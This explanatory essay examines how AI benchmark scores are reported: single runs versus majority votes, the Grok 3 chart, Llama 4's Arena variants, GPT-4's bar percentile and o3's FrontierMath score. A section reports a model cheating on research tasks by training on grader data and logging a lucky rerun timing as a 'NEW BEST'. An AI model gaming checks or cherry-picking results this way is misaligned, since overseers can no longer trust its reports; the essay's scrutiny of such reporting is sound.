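Reinforcement learning researchers had run into the same problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports that some research code included a search for the best random seed.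 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a later finding by Agarwal and colleagues that, on a benchmark of Atari games, comparing only the averages of five runs makes a useless change look helpful more than half the time.

### Five scores for one model

Developers can also combine several attempts into one score in different ways. Suppose a model takes a 30-problem contest. It always solves 14 of the problems and never solves four. It solves each of another eight half the time, and its wrong answers are all different. On each of the last four, it is right a quarter of the time but gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

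| Way of scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| One run | usually between 53.3% and 73.3% |
| Average of 64 runs | about 63.3% |
| Best of ten runs | 71.8% on average |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 73.3% |
| At least one right answer in ten attempts | 85.9% on average |

The average run solves 14 + 4 + 1 = 19 problems. Single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and 97% of them fall in the range shown. The best of ten runs scores higher than the others only by chance.

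A majority vote, also written cons@64 when there are 64 attempts, counts only the model's most common answer to each problem. All eight coin-flip problems count as solved, because the right answer comes up about 32 times and no wrong answer is nearly as common. The model solves none of the four problems with a trap, because the same wrong answer is the most common each time, whereas a single run solves one of them on average. Voting therefore raises the score on problems where the wrong answers vary, but lowers it where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. It also gives almost the same total every time, which can be mistaken for precision.

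The last row shows pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is right. The ordinary single-attempt score is called pass@1. A model's lead can nearly vanish or grow depending on which score is reported. In an analysis by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. For s1.1-7B, a model trained on worked solutions, the lead grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 10.9 with five and 13.5 with ten.

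All five scores have legitimate uses. Someone who asks a chatbot a question only once wants the average. A company that can run 64 attempts per problem, and whose problems have short answers that a program can compare, may want the majority vote. A score misleads when the reader can't tell which kind it is, or when a table puts two kinds side by side.

### The Grok 3 chart

Two kinds of score appeared side by side in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest then one week old. The post's text labels this figure cons@64. With one attempt per problem, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. The comparator, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, scored 86.6% on single attempts.

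An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI's chart had left out o3-mini's majority-vote score. Grok 3 solved about 23 of 30 problems on an average attempt, o3-mini solved 26, and Grok 3 with majority voting solved 28. Scoring only Grok 3 by majority vote turned its deficit of about three problems into a lead of two.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the allegation "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". His reply has some basis, since LatestLY cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though to compare its own models with one another. xAI had also labelled its method and published the single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could correct for the difference. But OpenAI's charts don't make xAI's comparison fair. A fair chart would have shown majority-vote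 scores for both models or single-attempt scores for both.

The test was also too short to settle which model was ahead. If the 30 problems are treated as a sample of contest mathematics, the standard errors are 7.6 points for Grok 3's single-attempt score and 6.2 for o3-mini's. If the two scores are also treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 9.9 points, which is larger than the 9.3-point gap. A paired analysis, which compares the models problem by problem, would probably reduce that error.

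xAI's "one attempt" score of 77.3% must be an average, as it should be, because fewer than five runs over 30 problems can't produce that figure. The post also gives Grok 3 mini 95.8% on AIME 2024, without a label in the text. A single majority vote over 30 problems can't produce that score, but it matches 115 right answers out of 120, which could mean an average over four runs or four votes, or partial credit for ties.

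Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* raises a different objection to xAI's charts for its next model. It calls some of them misleading because they included AIME scores that Grok 4 had achieved using Python, although human contestants work by hand. The analysis finds that these flaws don't undermine its overall conclusion about the model.

### Eight attempts and a best speedup

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, contains good and poor examples of how to report runs. The good example is a biology test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model gets a small set of measurements on genetic sequences, predicts how well other sequences will work, and designs new ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the American job market. Anthropic gave each of its models eight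 attempts and plotted each attempt as a point and the averages as lines.

Anthropic left attempts that scored below the median person off the plot. It disclosed in the caption that this removed one attempt by the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the prediction task and none by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Omitting an older model's worst attempt makes that model look better, so the omission doesn't flatter the new one. It is unclear from the caption whether the average plotted for Opus 4.5 includes the omitted attempt.

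Anthropic had set two thresholds for the test. A model passes the lower one if its average score beats three quarters of the people, and the higher one if its average beats the best person. Mythos Preview passed only the lower. The higher threshold is strict because it compares an average with the best of 57 results. In a test of dangerous abilities, a strict threshold makes it easier for the developer to conclude that the model is not yet dangerous. In the other biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic erred on the side of caution by generally reporting the higher of two scores, one from the ordinary model and one from a version without safeguards. Reporting the higher score would mildly exaggerate a model's ability in an advertisement, but in a safety test it guards against underestimating the model.

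The same card's results on automated AI research are harder to interpret. In one task, the model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic lists the "best speedup" as 399.42 times for Mythos Preview, 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 252.42 times for Opus 4.5. It does not print the number of trials beside these figures, and refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card for a detailed description of the tasks. There must have been more than one trial, since Anthropic writes that staff manually checked all the highest-scoring trials.

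A reader can't estimate a typical result from the best one without knowing the number of trials. Suppose the speedup varies between trials with a standard deviation of 65. The best of ten trials would average about 400 times for a model with a mean speedup of 300 times, and so would the best of two for a model with a mean of 363. Anthropic equates a speedup of 300 times with 40 hours of skilled human work, so a typical trial of the first model would only just reach that mark.

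Other entries in the table suggest how unstable such a maximum can be. The older Opus 4.5 beat the newer Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 427× with an experimental harness, more than Mythos Preview scored with the standard one. The table also mixes methods, giving an average speedup in the neighbouring row on training language models and the highest score in a row on a walking robot. The two decimals in 399.42 are false precision unless both the trials and the timing vary much less than these differences suggest.

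Anthropic also dropped trials that failed its validation checks, after finding that Mythos Preview had cheated in two of the tasks. In one, the model had found the grader's test data and trained on it. Excluding such trials is justified, though it would help to know how many were excluded. The kernel figure matters little, because Anthropic states that recent models have outgrown the whole set of tasks and that it did not use the results for its decision under its safety policy.

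### A lucky timing

Mythos Preview also selected favourable results itself. Anthropic's list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers includes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After optimising the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a timing of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although elsewhere it had written "same code, lucky measurement".

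The difference is 0.107 microseconds, or 1.4%. Anthropic puts the lucky timing at about two standard deviations from the norm, so one standard deviation is roughly 0.05 microseconds. If timings follow a bell curve, 160 reruns should produce three or four at least that fast, and 50 should produce one. Repeatedly timing unchanged code would therefore produce such a record.

Anthropic could catch this because it had the model's notes and the full list of experiments. For someone who saw only "7.473 microseconds", the only sign of a problem would have been the third decimal place. An AI model that runs experiments for a developer can introduce a best-of-k bias before any employee chooses what to publish, and the developer may not know that the result was selected from more than one run.

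### Five trials as a stated default

A developer can prevent much of this uncertainty by describing its method in one sentence. Anthropic did so in June 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card's coding results. Unless noted otherwise, the scores are averages over five trials, with the model at its maximum effort setting and default sampling.

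Whether five trials are enough depends on the length of the test. On a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 2.2 points, so an average of five has an error of at most 1 point from the model's randomness. On a 30-problem contest where single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of five still has an error of 2.2 points, or two thirds of a problem. The default covers only Anthropic's own models. The company took its competitors' scores from their own cards, so the number of runs may differ between columns of the table.

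## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: how many variants were tried

Developers can select among versions of a model as well as runs of one version. In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models with a high rank on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. Outside researchers then reported that Meta had tried 27 versions there before the launch. University researchers started the site in May 2023 and later turned it into a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

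### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. The operators, who described the system in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), call each such comparison a battle. A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that is also common in sports, to find the set of ratings that best explains all the votes at once. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which applies the method to 1.8 million of the site's battles, gives the expected score of a model rated Δ points above its opponent, with a tie counting as half a win:

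expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, a lead of 50 means 57.1%, and a lead of 100 means 64.0%.

A vote between two well-matched models is close to a coin flip, so it takes many votes to estimate a rating precisely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) derive a standard error of 347.4/√n points for a model with n votes against equally good opponents. The standard error is 11.0 points for 1,000 votes, 6.3 for 3,000 and 3.5 for 10,000, with 95% intervals of about ±22, ±12 and ±7. The formula treats the opponents' ratings as exactly known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

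When several models score within a few points of each other, a model's rank is less certain than it looks. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which runs from the model's best possible place to its worst. The best is one plus the number of other models whose entire confidence interval lies above the model's own interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's interval.

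### The Llama 4 that came second

Meta's announcement said that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two models it released, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which uses the Elo rating scale from chess. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a careful reader could miss the word "experimental". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first wrote on his software blog that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction saying that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

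heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had described the ranked version as optimised for "conversationality". The operators published more than 2,000 of its battles, and according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

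They then added the released model to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it stood in 32nd place by 11 April. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

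### Counting the hidden candidates

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names. Visitors voted on these models like any others, but the operators shared the ratings only with the developer. The operators also left battles involving these models out of the data they released, so Singh and colleagues had to count the models on the site itself.

Between January and March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each one, it asked both models "Who are you?", recorded the answers, asked something easy such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

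Using the answers, the researchers linked 27 code-named models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, and could not identify 14 models.

The count of 27 depends on the models' replies about their own identity, which are not always reliable. Some of the operators' own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT. Twenty of the 27 attributions are based on at least eight replies each, including 73 for a model called "kronus". The other seven, for "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", are based on one to four replies each. Those seven models all gave the name Llama, but another company's model built on Llama might have done the same. Two code names could also belong to the same model, and some of the 27 may have been candidates for a Llama 4 model other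 than Maverick. The count could also be too low, because the script sampled only a small share of battles and may have missed some variants. The operators disputed many of the paper's figures in their written reply, but not this one.

### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's variants. To measure how much a second try can raise a developer's best score, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B in Chatbot Arena under different names. The model belongs to Cohere, which employs several of the researchers and competes with Meta. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

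*The Leaderboard Illusion* presents the 17-point gap between two identical copies of a model as evidence that multiple submissions help even when the models are the same. The gap is also about the size that chance would produce. The printed intervals, roughly ±21 points, imply a standard error of 11 points per copy, or about 1,000 votes each. The standard error of the difference is then 15 points, so two identical models will score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

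Two late-stage versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is 2.2 standard errors, so the versions probably differed in quality. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of what they obtained, so it is unclear whether they selected the pair.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

If a developer tests 27 equally good candidates, the highest score will exceed that candidate's true rating by two standard errors on average. That is 13 rating points with 3,000 votes per candidate and 22 points with 1,000. A 22-point lead would make a model appear to win 53% of its battles against an equally good model.

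Real variants differ in quality, which increases both the winner's lead over the average variant and the share of that lead that is real. If true ratings and errors both follow bell curves, that share is, on average, the variance of the true ratings divided by the variance of the measured ratings. The table applies this formula to 27 variants.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true ratings | Winner's average lead, 3,000 votes each | Part due to luck | Part that is real | Part due to luck with 1,000 votes each |
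|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 13 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues call the whole lead "bias" and write that it does not vanish no matter how many votes come in. The part that remains is the winner's real advantage with the site's voters, so a rating that includes it is correct. That rating may still be unfair to a rival with only one entry. In another of their simulations, a developer with the weaker family of models ranks higher because only that developer can pick its best variant.

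The paper's best-known simulation shows how much the best score rises as a developer tests more variants. The revised text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still lists about 100 points for ten. Both results depend on how much the simulated variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires 65. Nobody outside Meta and the site's operators knows the standard deviation for Meta's variants. The Aya-Vision-32B pair suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points in true quality, but one pair is very weak evidence.

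For Llama 4, luck probably added between a few points and 22. In the live tests, a 17-point gap contained four other models and a 38-point gap contained nine, so 22 points might move a model five or six places but are unlikely to move it thirty. Most of the drop from 2nd to 32nd must have come from the switch to a different model. Private testing may have helped Meta find a version that voters really preferred, but the public could not download that version.

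### Unequal battles and retired models

Private testing was one of several complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles on its busiest day in their sample, while Reka, a small developer, appeared in 5 of 151 on its own busiest day. Daily maximums favour developers with many models on the site, but chance could hardly produce so wide a gap.

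More battles give a developer a more precise rating and more examples of what voters ask and like. To test whether such examples help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the site. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve.

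The paper also reports that the operators had "silently deprecated" 205 of 243 public models, meaning that these models averaged ten battles or fewer over a period in March and April 2025. Only 47 models were on the official list of retired models. The two counts add up to 252, so at least nine of the 205 must have been on the official list and were not silent removals. Low activity affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Removal can distort ratings because visitors' questions change over time, and a retired model keeps a rating based on the older questions. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. This shows that such distortion is possible, but not how large it is on the real site.

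### The operators' reply

The operators first responded on X. The Decoder reports that they defended private testing as a way to find the variant that people like best, and stressed that they published scores only for models that developers went on to release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that they didn't address the point he found most interesting. A developer could still enter dozens of models, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished.

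LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gave a longer answer, mainly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. The operators objected that the original chart did not simulate any votes. Singh and colleagues had drawn random numbers around 1200, and the spread they chose determined the result. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators put the effect for identical submissions at a tenth of the claimed size. They estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The bell-curve calculation gives 14, and the revised paper gives 18 because its approximation overestimates the effect. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck adds, but they disagree on whether the part of the winner's lead that reflects real quality counts as a distortion.

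The operators added that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive, but how quickly depends on whether the rating still includes the pre-release votes. If 3,000 of those votes remain, 60% of the bias is left after 2,000 new votes, and reducing it to a tenth takes 27,000 new votes. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias at once.

The operators replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the scores are not evidence of any difference. This is right for that pair, but intervals can overlap even when there is evidence of a difference. The intervals of the two Aya-Vision-32B versions also overlap, though their scores differ by more than two standard errors.

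They also rejected the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, so most of the disagreement is over whether open-weight models count as open.

The operators answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. They denied having an unstated policy, saying that their rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published under the group's earlier name (LMSYS, 2024), did limit the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But the operators also promised that a future version would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests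 that earlier versions had not spelled this out.

Their last objection concerned a claimed 112% performance gain, the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% in the training experiment. The experiment measured performance on ArenaHard, which uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that human voters would have responded the same way.

Singh and colleagues accepted some of these points. The revised paper includes the confidence intervals for the live tests, halves the simulated gain in the main text and covers identical variants in an appendix. In the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the abstract attributes the 112% to ArenaHard and keeps the finding that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

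### What changed on the site

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) added the promised sentence on multiple variants to its policy. If more than ten variants had been tested at the same time, LMArena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all votes behind the public leaderboard.

The "provisional" label would have shown readers that a developer had tested more than ten variants. But in September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that a developer had tested anonymously before release, and later versions of the policy no longer include the ten-variant rule. The new tag covers more models but gives less information about each, because it doesn't distinguish the best of two variants from the best of 27.

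Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The same policy allows Arena to list a model after 1,000 votes, down from the usual 3,000 a year earlier. At 1,000 votes, picking the best of 27 identical variants raises the expected score by 22 points, compared with 13 at 3,000 votes.

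Arena's most recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple variants and does not require anyone to publish how many. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Willison had asked for a footnote with the number tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. The omission matters because private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

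### Checking a rank in a launch post

The quickest check is to compare the model's name on the leaderboard with the product's name. An extra word such as "experimental", "preview" or "chat" may mean that the score belongs to another version. Meta's announcement contained two of these words. The difference can be innocent, and the leaderboard's operators may even have introduced it. In December 2025, Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" because the longer name described the tested variant better. Even then, the rank is evidence about the version voters saw, and a reader needs a separate score for the released one.

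A developer can also report a rank without saying how many candidates it entered. The reader then can't calculate the effect of selection, but can estimate how large it might be. The standard error is 347.4 divided by the square root of the model's vote count, and the top scorer among 27 equally good candidates will be overrated by about twice that on average. At 3,000 votes, selection alone could produce a lead of less than about 13 points, before allowing for the ordinary error in the rival's rating. The missing number is not itself a sign that the developer tried many variants, because developers differ widely. In the 2025 count, Meta, Google and Amazon had at least seven each, but OpenAI had three, Nvidia two, and xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun one each.

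## GPT-4's bar exam rank and o3's FrontierMath score: what outside checks changed

A rank also depends on who else is ranked. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model's best-known result was passing a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

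In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had reached 2%. GPT-4 and o3 are both long out of date, but outsiders examined GPT-4's bar exam rank and o3's FrontierMath score unusually closely.

### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so the group is its denominator. OpenAI did not name the group. Its appendix attributes percentiles like this one to "official score distributions", but none of the sources it lists covers the Uniform Bar Exam, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The rank probably came from the legal researchers who ran the simulated exam with OpenAI. Their draft paper mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting, which was the Illinois exam of February 2019, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

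Illinois holds the exam in February and July, and most people who take it in February have failed it before. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalculated GPT-4's rank against other groups. The score is the same in every row of the table.

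| Comparison group | Whole exam (298 of 400) | Multiple choice (158 of 200) | Essays (140 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois 2019 | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate the spread of scores. He doubled the national multiple-choice average for first-time takers, 143.8, to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam, and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. He then found the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, since only one value puts the right share of people below the pass mark. His result implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so a score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above the average.

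To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. About 30% of scores on the curve fall below 270, and 62% fall below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore scores higher than about 32 of every 70 people who remain, or 45%. His abstract says 48%, which doesn't fit his other numbers. These estimates are rougher than the July figure because they combine a national average with one state's pass rate.

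The fairest comparison group depends on the claim. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argues for comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who pass if the point is to compare it with actual lawyers. VnExpress reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion that the model belongs near the 68th percentile. Their choice of the February chart may have been innocent. Illinois stopped publishing percentiles when it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019, so that chart was probably the newest available.

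GPT-4 scored 28 points above the passing score, so it passed regardless of which group of test takers it is compared with. GPT-3.5 also ranks lower in the re-analysis, at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4's improvement over it is still about 60 percentile points.

### The two halves of the exam

Martínez also checked the score itself. He ran the 200 multiple-choice questions 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original researchers' 18 runs. His 95% confidence interval, 74.7% to 76.4%, is narrow because it counts all 10,000 answers as separate observations. That is reasonable for checking whether a rerun matches the original on the same questions. But for predicting GPT-4's score on a different bar exam, the sample is 200 questions, and the interval is about 6 points either way.

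By Martínez's conversions, 6 percentage points of accuracy correspond to about 10 points on the exam. Chance in which questions were asked could therefore have put GPT-4 anywhere from about the 51st to the 72nd percentile of first-time takers. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. With a bare instruction to answer the question, the model got 70.9% right, which would put it in the 64th percentile of first-time takers on this half of the exam. With a detailed prompt and worked examples, it got 79.5% right, which would put it in the 87th percentile, so the original test had not measured the model's best performance.

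GPT-4's essay score is less certain. Official graders train on a common set of essays and follow a detailed marking guide. The original researchers, who were lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. They did not grade blind at first, but independent lawyers later gave blinded samples marks at least as high. If the true essay score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on essays but still pass the exam.

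A careful reader could have suspected a problem in 2023 from OpenAI's own table. GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, half of which is writing, yet it did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, or on two school English exams. When a developer gives a percentile without naming the population, the raw score is safer to rely on, and a reader can look up how recent first-time takers did.

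### Two scores for o3

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced o3's FrontierMath score during a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to BusinessGhana, he said that "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. The Decoder gives the exact score as 25.2%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, published the results of its own test, in which the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, concluded that readers should "dig into the version numbers". But several things besides the version had changed.

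| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | unreleased preview | released o3, tuned for chat and products |
| Computing budget | "aggressive", amount unstated | Epoch AI's standard limit |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | probably 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | about 10% |
| Wilson 95% interval | 19.4% to 32.0% | 7.1% to 14.0% |

The intervals don't overlap, and the 15-point gap is about four times its standard error. If the tests had been equally hard and the models equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so sampling error alone can't explain the gap.

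The sample size for the first interval is a guess. A single pass over 180 problems can't produce 25.2%, because 45 right answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. Three passes would fit, with 136 right out of 540. One pass over a smaller set would also fit, if the set had at least 103 problems. Even with 103, the interval would run from 18% to 34%, well above Epoch AI's.

### What each explanation can account for

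Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's test, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing, or a different set of problems. According to BusinessGhana, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and "real-world use cases", and that the model's benchmark results might therefore differ from December's.

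The change of problems can explain only part of the gap. The released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems in the later set. Suppose that set contains all 180 problems from the earlier one, except for any of the ten that Epoch AI had made public. If all 29 solved problems were among the 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on the earlier set. If the earlier set also included the ten public problems and o3 had solved every one, it would have scored 22%. Both cases are extreme, so changing the problems probably made a difference of a few points.

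The computing budget and the scoring method are probably the main reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI's December announcement already contained two scores for the same model, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that one was at most 10% and the other at least 25%. The lower score roughly matches what Epoch AI later measured, so a change of settings was enough to produce the whole gap with the same model and problems.

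Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the change was. Glazer listed extreme computing, tools, better software around the model and majority voting as possible explanations, and was "pretty sure" that the public could not get such performance from the model. The score's meaning depends on the method, because a model that finds a solution after much longer computation has still solved the problem, whereas counting the best of several attempts requires someone to know which attempt was right.

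OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows how far such choices can move a score. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini scored 20% when it had eight tries at each problem, and 32% on the first try with a Python tool. Epoch AI, whose harness also lets models run Python, measured 11%. Glazer, who had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long and said the model often caught its own errors before answering. More computing seems to have improved the mathematics, at least for o3-mini.

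Epoch AI's limit on tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) may have lowered scores. In November 2025, it raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. The old limit was presumably 100,000, and it is unclear how often o3 reached it in April. Epoch AI's 10% is a better guide than OpenAI's 25% to what a customer could get, but the released model might have been able to score higher.

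The change of model probably contributed too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, tested the preview in December and the released model in April. OpenAI confirmed to it that the two were different models and that the product did not offer the preview's level of computing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at its higher one. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

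That drop does not directly carry over to FrontierMath, because OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the puzzle dataset but did not train the released model on it directly. The two models also used different computing settings, which again explains part of the drop.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks, with 82% accuracy. Counting the missing answers as failures would lower that to about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first. A developer that published only the 82% would have reported a higher score than either complete run produced.

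### Who paid for the test

OpenAI had commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems and owned them, though many people assumed that no AI company had them. They assumed this because the problems were unpublished, which was supposed to ensure that no model had seen them in training (Fortune, 2025). Under the terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

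Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's support before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. On the day of the o3 livestream, it added an acknowledgement of that support to its paper, but did not mention OpenAI's ownership of the problems or access to them. Those details came out in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the group had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

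The 25% score from December was therefore OpenAI's own measurement, on a test it had paid for and had the answers to. This is a conflict of interest whether or not OpenAI misused its access. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Glazer believed the score was legitimate but, in a comment quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had finished an independent test.

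Access to the answers is a poor explanation for the gap between 25% and 10%. If o3 had memorised solutions, it should have done well at the lower setting too. But access could have raised both scores somewhat, and Epoch AI's April result doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI had most of those solutions as well.

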